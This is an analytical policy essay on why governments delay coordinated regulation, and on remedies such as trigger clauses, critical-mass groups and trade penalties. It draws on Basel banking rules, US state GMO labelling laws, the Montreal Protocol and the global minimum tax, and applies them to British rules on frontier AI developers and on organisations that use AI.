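The talks before the Basel accord stalled partly for this reason. Regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, but Germany and Switzerland argued that their own rules were good enough and that only other countries should act. In 1984 a working group devised a way to compare capital levels between countries. The comparison showed that Swiss banks held about 7% of their assets as capital, while French banks held less than 2%. Agreement became harder once each government could see how much it would have to change. The deadlock began to break in January 1987, when the United States and Britain announced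 a standard of their own.

Talking can prolong a delay. Genschel and Plümper, in *Kommunikation und Kooperation*, conclude from the history of banking regulation that communication sometimes disrupts or even prevents cooperation. Farrell and Saloner found in 1985 that talks help when the parties want the same thing but can worsen inertia when they don't. If governments disagree about what AI rules should contain, they may learn at a large summit how far apart they are.

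Rival standards can also make others wait. Rysman models a market in which competing companies prefer different standards to stand out, and consumers put off buying either. If one standard is removed, consumers adopt the other immediately. A small country choosing between an American and a European approach to AI might wait for a similar reason, especially if it expects one to disappear.

### Three tests

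Outsiders can't observe these payoffs, but they can watch whether a government prepares while it waits and acts when its condition is met, and they can ask whether it would accept a binding joint rule.

| Reason for the delay | Does it prepare? | Does it act when others do? | Would it accept a binding joint rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only for an enforceable agreement | No | Yes, if others cannot cheat |
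| Chicken | Only in case nobody else acts | No | Yes, if the alternative is no rule |
| Bargaining over terms | Yes, it drafts its own version | Yes, if holding out has failed | Yes, but it argues over the content |
| Opposition to the rule | No | No | No |

A government in an assurance game has good reason to draft a bill and train inspectors while it waits, because it will want to act as soon as others do. But governments can also prepare for show, so what a government does once its condition for acting is met is better evidence of its motives. A government that sets a new condition each time was probably not in an assurance game.

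A government's willingness to accept a joint rule helps show whether it is waiting for other countries or opposes the rule itself. But a government that opposes the rule can appear willing by asking for a joint version that is unlikely to happen. Luxembourg said that any coordination of interest taxes should take place in the OECD, which included more of the competing financial centres, rather than in Europe. Its concern was reasonable, because savers could move their money to Switzerland, but its demand also protected its own business. A government that insists on a wider agreement should say which countries would be enough.

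### The Basel III delays

Britain passes the preparation test on bank capital. The Bank of England published near-final rules in September 2024, before it decided to wait for clarity about American plans. It issued final rules in January 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026).

The condition was only partly met. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) explains that the American proposals of March 2026 replaced a 2023 plan. But on 1 December the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Britain had kept its January 2027 date for most of the package anyway, which suggests that it wanted to know roughly what the Americans would do but did not need them to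 act first.

There is other evidence that countries can gain by raising capital requirements alone. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, note that several countries set standards above Basel III, which a simple race to the bottom would not produce. In their model, stricter requirements improve the quality of the banks that operate in a country. If the improvement is large enough, a country that moves alone gains, at least for ordinary lending.

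The rules for banks that calculate trading risk with their own models look more like a dispute over terms. Devasabai (2026) reported in *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* that in April 2026 Britain was reviewing the American and European proposals before finalising these rules. By September, Wilkes (2026) reported in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*, British regulators were struggling to keep up with American changes that give banks more reason to use their own models. Wilkes had already reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the EU was also planning permanent changes to match American rules. Britain and the EU already had a common standard from 2019, but the United States got them to reconsider it by moving late.

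Some of Britain's delay may reflect a wish for lighter rules rather than waiting for other countries. When Britain delayed the package in January 2025, the Labour government was pressing regulators to do more for growth, RTÉ reported. When the Bank of England later postponed the rules on banks' own models, it also eased capital requirements for mid-sized banks, according to White and Tabahriti. That easing did not depend on American plans.

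### Rules for frontier developers

Britain's preparations for frontier AI rules are mainly diplomatic. Business Quarter reports that the AI Security Institute will publish technical proposals before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government has not published a draft bill, which it would need to act quickly after an agreement.

Nobody can check before the November 2027 summit whether the government will act on its main condition, the Manchester Compact, and its record with earlier conditions is not encouraging. It is also unclear whether the government would accept a binding joint rule. Constantin reports that Reynolds called a legal duty to test models counter-productive. But Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wants testing before release to become the norm. An international duty would meet Reynolds's objection if he opposes only Britain acting alone, but if he thinks compulsory testing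 is a bad idea anywhere, he is not in an assurance game. In October, Breese found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The answer also depends on the rule. The experience of other industries suggests the following classification, though nobody has measured the payoffs for AI:

| Rule adopted by a mid-sized country | Why moving alone might gain or lose | Effect on a country that waits | Most likely game |
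|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training models | Developers can train elsewhere | It gains the investment | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Outside testing before sale | Models may arrive late or not at all | It learns from published results | Assurance game |
| Incident reporting | Earlier warnings at little cost | It gains little unless reports are shared | Harmony |
| Checks on use by banks and hospitals | Local people are safer and customers stay | It gains almost nothing | Harmony |

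Reynolds's argument is therefore strongest for testing, if developers would in fact withhold their models. If they would accept a test, Britain should require one without waiting for other countries. Sharing incident reports could turn Harmony into Chicken, because other governments would get the warnings without passing a law. The first country could avoid this by sharing detailed reports only with countries that have a similar reporting duty, though in an emergency it should warn everyone.

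### Rules for users of AI

A government has much less reason to wait before regulating how organisations use AI, because such a rule protects local people whatever other countries do. British patients also gain little from a French law on French hospitals, so Britain has no reason to hope that France will go first.

Suppose a rule on hospitals' diagnostic systems is worth 4 a year to Britain whether or not France adopts it, and a French rule is worth nothing to Britain. Britain then loses 4 for each year it delays its rule to seek an agreement with France.

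Britain may still have good reasons not to pass such a law. Business Quarter notes that organisations that use AI already have duties under data protection, equality and consumer law. If those duties are enough, the benefit of a new rule may be less than its cost. But the government can check whether they are enough by examining British law and hospitals. It needs help from abroad mainly to get test results from foreign developers.

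### What if some countries want no rule?

The four games assume that every country would gain if all of them adopted the rule, but some governments may disagree. Oye calls a situation Deadlock if at least one party prefers no cooperation to mutual cooperation. Oye also passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that, when states are in conflict, analysts should consider whether the states have any common interest before asking why those states failed to pursue it.

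This objection is strong in the case of a binding global rule on frontier developers, because Washington opposes global governance of AI. If the Trump administration thinks a joint rule would leave the United States worse off by 1 even after everyone else had adopted it, no promise from Britain would change its answer. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board to secure global guardrails. If so, Britain is waiting for the United States to agree to a rule it may never want.

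But governments can disagree about one rule and agree about another. Washington might reject an international licensing body but accept a common format for incident reports. Governments also change their preferences, sometimes quickly. Germany abandoned its interest tax in 1989, but its constitutional court forced it to reconsider in 1991, and by 1993 it was campaigning for a European tax. Congress might likewise support rules in 2029 that the United States opposes in 2026.

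Other countries could face a coordination failure among themselves despite American opposition. Britain, Canada and Australia might all gain from requiring the same test, even if the United States never joined. Their access to American models would depend on how much developers would lose by leaving all three markets at once.

A government that decides the United States will never agree to a rule has no reason to keep waiting for it to do so. It should compare the rule's benefits with its costs, assuming the United States will stay out. If the benefits are larger, it should adopt the rule, alone or with other countries. Otherwise it should say that it has decided against the rule, so that companies and voters do not keep expecting it.

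## What ends mutual waiting

Countries have stopped waiting for each other in several ways. Some passed laws that would take effect only once others joined. Others started with a small group of large markets, or penalised countries that stayed out. Disasters have also pushed several governments to act within a few years of each other. These remedies affect governments' incentives differently, so one that ends a coordination failure may fail to persuade a government that opposes the rule.

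### Laws that start when enough others join

A trigger clause brings a law into force only when enough other jurisdictions have adopted a similar one. In 2013 Connecticut became the first American state to pass a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, but companies would not have to use the labels until other states had passed similar laws. Scientists broadly agree that such food is safe to eat, so the case is better evidence of how laws spread than of whether this one was needed.

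According to the official summary, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Genetically Engineered Food* (2013), the law could take effect only after four other states passed similar laws. At least one of them had to border Connecticut, and those in the north-east had to have more than 20 million people in total. New York had 19.4 million, so New York and any other north-eastern state would have met the population condition. The north-eastern states other than New York and Pennsylvania had 19.7 million in total, so the law could not take effect unless one of those two joined.

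A trigger removes the risk of moving alone. In the earlier example of an assurance game, a country that is alone in requiring tests of AI models loses 2. If its law has a trigger, it loses nothing, because the law doesn't take effect until the other country acts. If that happens, both gain 4. In that game, passing a law with a trigger is never worse than waiting and sometimes much better. But if a country would gain from a rule even alone, as it probably would from incident reporting, a trigger only delays the gain.

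People disagreed about why Connecticut's GMO labelling law had a trigger clause. Governor Dannel Malloy said the law would encourage other states to act (State of Connecticut, 2013). Common Dreams' *Hopes for 'Critical Mass in the Marketplace' Grow* (2013) reported that the clause was meant to spare local farms the cost of labelling until the whole region had adopted it. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2013) took the clause as an admission that labels would hurt the state's economy. But International Business Times' *'Army of Lobbyists' Led By Monsanto Helped Neuter GMO Labeling Law* reported that the industry's lobbyists had helped persuade legislators to add the triggers.

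These accounts are compatible, because a trigger protects supporters of a law from moving alone and also lets opponents vote for a law they expect never to take effect. The height of the threshold suggests which group prevailed. Nutritional Outlook's *Connecticut and Maine's GMO-labeling bills are dormant until other states join in* warned that meeting Connecticut's threshold could take decades if the three largest nearby states did not act. Maine passed a law with its own trigger, and Vermont passed one without. Together they provided two of the four states and 2 million of the 20 million people Connecticut required, and neither state borders Connecticut.

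A small difference in thresholds can decide whether anyone moves. Suppose five countries all want a rule, but each needs a certain number of others to have moved before it will:

| Country | Others it needs | If A needs nobody | If A needs one other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 1 | Adopts first | Waits |
| B | 1 | Adopts second | Waits |
| C | 2 | Adopts third | Waits |
| D | 3 | Adopts fourth | Waits |
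| E | 4 | Adopts last | Waits |

If A needs no other country to go first, all five adopt the rule in turn. If A needs one, none does, although the average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots while an almost identical crowd goes home. An observer who saw all five countries doing nothing might conclude that none wanted the rule, even though all five would have adopted it if A had been willing to go first.

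The wording of a trigger can solve part of this problem. Connecticut's trigger counted laws that other states had enacted, even if those laws had not yet taken effect. If all five countries passed conditional laws with this kind of trigger, each would have four partners and all the laws could take effect together, even though A needs one other country. But five parliaments would first have to spend time on laws with no immediate effect.

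### Vermont acted without a condition

Vermont passed its GMO labelling law in 2014, with a fixed start date of 1 July 2016. The state had only 626,000 people, about 0.2% of the American population, so food companies could have stopped selling there at little cost. Several of the largest instead announced labels for the whole country. General Mills said that labelling for a single state would significantly raise its costs, according to MPR News' *How little Vermont got big food companies to label GMOs* (2016). ConAgra and Campbell also found national labels the easiest way to comply, according to Grainews' *ConAgra, Kellogg, Mars to label for GMOs in U.S* (2016).

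A small jurisdiction can have its own Brussels effect if its rule is cheap to follow everywhere but expensive to follow only there. Printing a few extra words on every box costs little, while keeping separate boxes for Vermont is harder, presumably because the same warehouses supply several states. An AI label would be easier to limit to one market than a label on a box.

Industry trade groups sued Vermont, arguing among other things that the law restricted their freedom of speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws*. Companies that had preferred no labelling law now had a reason to want a national one that would override Vermont's. Congress passed such a law in July 2016, and Vermont's attorney general stopped enforcing the state law after about a month, as Gerrard reported in *Vermont will not enforce GMO labeling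 law* (2016).

The national law was weaker. Companies could put a digital code on the package instead of words, and the government could not fine those that broke the rules, according to the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry's *A National Bioengineering Labeling Disclosure Standard* (2016). Labels became compulsory only in January 2022, and refined sugar and oil were exempt if tests could not detect modified DNA in them. Officials expected no health benefits. They estimated a first-year cost of $570 million to $3.9 billion and an annual benefit of $190 million to $565 million, mostly from sparing companies the need to comply with differing state laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard*.

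Vermont ended the waiting, but supporters of labelling got a much weaker rule than the one Vermont had passed. A country that regulates AI first could likewise come under pressure to replace a strict national rule with a weak international one.

### Two financial centres, then three

Talks on a common standard for bank capital had stalled by 1986, although all the central banks involved worried about bank failures, especially after Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not meet its debt payments. The US Federal Reserve faced conflicting demands after Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, collapsed in 1984. Congress wanted rules that would make banks safer, but the American Bankers Association warned that it would oppose any that applied only to American banks.

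Genschel and Plümper describe how the Federal Reserve got out of this position. In July 1986 it approached the Bank of England, whose system was similar enough to make agreement easy. The two negotiated in secret for six months and announced their standard in January 1987. Other central banks were furious, but banks in their countries needed to do business in New York and London, and the two governments might make access to those markets depend on the new standard.

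Japan had the most to lose because seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese and competed partly by holding little capital. But it was already in a trade dispute with Washington and did not want a second dispute, so it joined later in 1987 after obtaining some revisions. Germany and Switzerland then gave in, because their banks could hardly avoid a standard that applied in all three financial centres. The wider group produced a draft that December and the final Basel accord in July 1988.

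Recruiting Japan weakened the standard. The accord let banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which suited Japanese banks because they owned a lot of shares. Much of that capital disappeared when Tokyo share prices began collapsing in 1990.

Genschel and Plümper attribute the success mainly to a small critical mass, the smallest group whose members each gain from adopting even if nobody else joins. In the earlier example, a country that requires tests gains 4 before subtracting the first-mover penalty, P, which is 6 if it acts alone. If one partner cuts the penalty to 3, each of the two countries gains 1 whatever other countries do, so the critical mass is two. If it takes four partners to bring the penalty below 4, the critical mass is five.

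The regulators believed that three countries were enough to set rules on bank capital, because no international bank could give up doing business in New York, London and Tokyo all at once. No similarly small group was enough for the European plan for a common tax on interest, because the plan could not work without Luxembourg and perhaps Switzerland. A larger group leaves fewer outsiders to undercut it but brings in more members who disagree, so cooperation is easiest when a group that is large enough to gain from it is still small enough to agree.

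Political scientists dispute whether the accord benefited everyone. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, presented it as a response to a shared problem. New financial instruments had made national rules largely ineffective at keeping global banks safe, and governments turned to joint talks as they learned more about the risks. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, concluded that the accord offered no joint gains. In their view, American politicians wanted to satisfy voters at home while shifting income from Japanese banks to American ones, and they got agreement only by using their market power to rule out the status quo.

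The implied threat to market access and Japan's reluctance both support Oatley and Nabors. The later spread of the standard to about 100 countries is weaker evidence for Kapstein than it seems, because once credit rating agencies judged banks by the accord, a country was better off inside it than outside, even if it would have preferred no accord at all. The American and British governments probably did solve a problem they shared. But if Japan would have preferred no accord, they made joining its least bad option rather than rescuing it from a coordination failure.

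### Making it expensive to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop buying products that contained them. A factory owner therefore gained little by moving to a country outside the treaty, because the factory could no longer sell to the largest markets.

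The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. When few countries have joined, an outsider can still trade with most of the world and does better by staying out. Once enough have joined, the lost trade costs an outsider more than complying would. The usual example is South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and electronics, which joined in 1992. The treaty also could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, had ratified it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

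The trade measures were only one reason. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and the benefits of cutting CFCs were very large. American officials estimated that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, would therefore have gained by acting alone, an advantage that many agreements lack.

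The global minimum tax applies a similar penalty to tax havens. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% wherever they operate. If a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, it pays €5 million there, and under the agreement another country can collect roughly the missing €10 million. The low rate no longer attracts the company, and the haven gives up €10 million that it could have collected itself. Ireland and Bermuda raised their rates for such companies to 15%. In effect, the rule solved the problem Luxembourg had posed in 1989, because a haven could no longer profit by staying out.

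This pressure did not work against the United States, which never adopted the agreed rules. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. That June the G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main cross-border charges, and Congress dropped the tax. More than 140 countries accepted the arrangement in January 2026. American companies still pay top-up taxes that a country charges on profits earned within its borders, and the United States has its own minimum taxes, but the other countries gave up much of their power to penalise the largest economy for staying out.

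A penalty works only if the countries that impose it can withstand retaliation. The United States supported the Montreal Protocol, but it would probably oppose a group of countries that barred untested American AI models. The dispute over the global minimum tax suggests that such a group might back down.

### Disasters

Between 1957 and 1961, many pregnant women in dozens of countries took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962, Britain set up a committee to review new drugs in 1963, and the European Economic Community issued common rules in 1965.

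A disaster like this raises B, the benefit that governments expect from a rule, in many countries at once. Each government also knows that the others have seen the same evidence, so it has more reason to expect them to act too. In an assurance game, that may be enough for all of them to act.

Governments in a hurry tend to pass whatever bill is ready. The American drug law of 1962, passed after the thalidomide disaster, grew out of a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver that was mainly about drug prices and had been making little progress. Its best-known new requirement was that companies prove their drugs work. That may well be a sensible requirement, but the disaster was not evidence for it, because thalidomide's problem was safety and an American official had already kept it off the market under the existing law. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced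 each year had fallen by more than half, and argued that the law did patients more harm than good. Critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962.

A shock can get a government to promise action without producing a finished law. After thalidomide, Britain did not pass a full medicines law until 1968, and West Germany, where the drug had done the most damage, did not pass one until 1976.

Australia decided to regulate frontier developers after a much smaller shock, the breach of its health portal, but nobody can count on the next one being small. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that developers have no known way to make sure a model consistently acts as they intend, as Faisal reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). A government that expects to legislate after an incident should at least draft the law beforehand, while it has time to think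 about what the law is for.

### Which remedies suit AI?

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China. An agreement between those two countries would be the closest match to the 1987 accord. It would bind most of these companies and leave other countries little reason to hesitate. Trump has rejected working with China on AI safety, so other countries have to consider what they could do without such an agreement.

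#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, ratify it. This works like a trigger clause with a low threshold, since no country is bound until at least four others have ratified it too. Yet no signatory had ratified it by February 2026.

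Fear of moving first can hardly explain that delay, because the convention mostly deals with matters on which a country gains by acting alone. Ratification takes up officials' and legislators' time and wins ministers little credit, so a trigger does not help much. The convention would also do little about frontier models, because it mainly covers public bodies, lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, and exempts national security.

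Counting countries is also a poor way to measure critical mass in AI. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino are among the signatories, and their ratifications would not change any frontier developer's plans. A treaty on testing models could instead count customers or revenue, much as the Montreal Protocol counted consumption. But if the threshold could not be met without the United States, Washington could keep the treaty from taking effect, just as New York and Pennsylvania together could with Connecticut's law.

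#### Powers prepared in advance

A parliament can pass a law that lets ministers bring a duty into force later by order. When partner countries are ready, the government can act in weeks instead of spending a year on a bill. This suits a government that really intends to follow others. Britain's cyber security bill contains a power of this general kind.

An open-ended power to bring a law into force does nothing to make a reluctant minister use it. Britain's Easter Act of 1928 would fix the date of Easter within a single week in April. Before bringing it into force, the government must consider the views of the churches, which have never agreed on a date. Almost a century later, the Act has still not taken effect. An AI law with a similar power could also never take effect, while ministers could point to it as proof that they had acted.

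#### Conditions set by several middle-sized markets

Britain, Canada and Australia could agree that no developer may sell a frontier model in any of the three without passing the same outside test. Together they have about 140 million people. The company in the earlier example earned €1 a year per resident and would spend €200 million to make its product comply everywhere. It would leave all three countries, because it would lose only €140 million by doing so. If Japan joined, the group would have about 260 million people and the company would comply. If compliance cost half as much, the original three would be enough. The critical mass therefore depends on the test as well as on the countries, and a group that wants to stay small should choose a test that is cheap to comply with.

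These governments already cooperate. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information about frontier risks, work together on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). A joint statement by Britain and Norway in November also covers AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such partnerships could help produce a common test, as the similarity between American and British bank supervision did in 1986. But cooperation between testing institutes does not by itself oblige developers to do anything.

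The group would have less leverage than the banking pair had, because no international bank could do without New York and London, but an AI developer could survive without Britain, Canada and Australia. Developers would find it much harder to leave a group that included the EU. The three could also make joining easier by accepting test results that developers already produce for European regulators. Before announcing a rule, they would need to agree on what each would do if Washington threatened one member with tariffs and offered another an exemption.

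#### A G20 agreement

The G20's main attraction is that it includes both the United States and China, but either could block or weaken a rule. By setting a common start date and a common format for incident reports, a G20 agreement could end waiting among governments that want the same thing but doubt each other's intentions.

Burnham could use the summit to find a smaller group of governments that want more than principles. If the full G20 produced only principles, this group could announce, without the others' permission, a binding test that would start once their markets covered a stated number of people. The 1987 announcement upset the other central banks, but it did more to advance a common standard than several years of talks among all of them.

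#### Matching the remedy to the reason

| Why a government is waiting | What could end it | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| It would act if others did (assurance game) | A trigger clause or a common start date | Outside testing that starts once enough markets require it |
| It gains by undercutting others (prisoner's dilemma) | A critical mass that penalises outsiders | Conditions on every model sold, including where and how a developer trained it |
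| It hopes another country will do the work (Chicken) | Dividing the work | Britain and Canada each evaluate different risks and share the results |
| It wants its own version to win | A few large markets that settle on one | Smaller countries accept tests designed for the EU |
| It knows too little | A cheap duty that produces information | Incident reporting |
| It opposes the rule | A change of government or of opinion, sometimes after a disaster | None of the agreements above |

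Britain could combine some of these remedies in one statute. Incident reporting needs no trigger, and if ministers insisted on one, the EU and California have already met any reasonable threshold. No large market clearly requires outside testing before release yet, so Parliament could let that duty start once countries with a combined population of 200 million had adopted the same test. It could also set a deadline for MPs to vote either to start the duty anyway or to repeal it, so that the law could not stay dormant as Connecticut's did.
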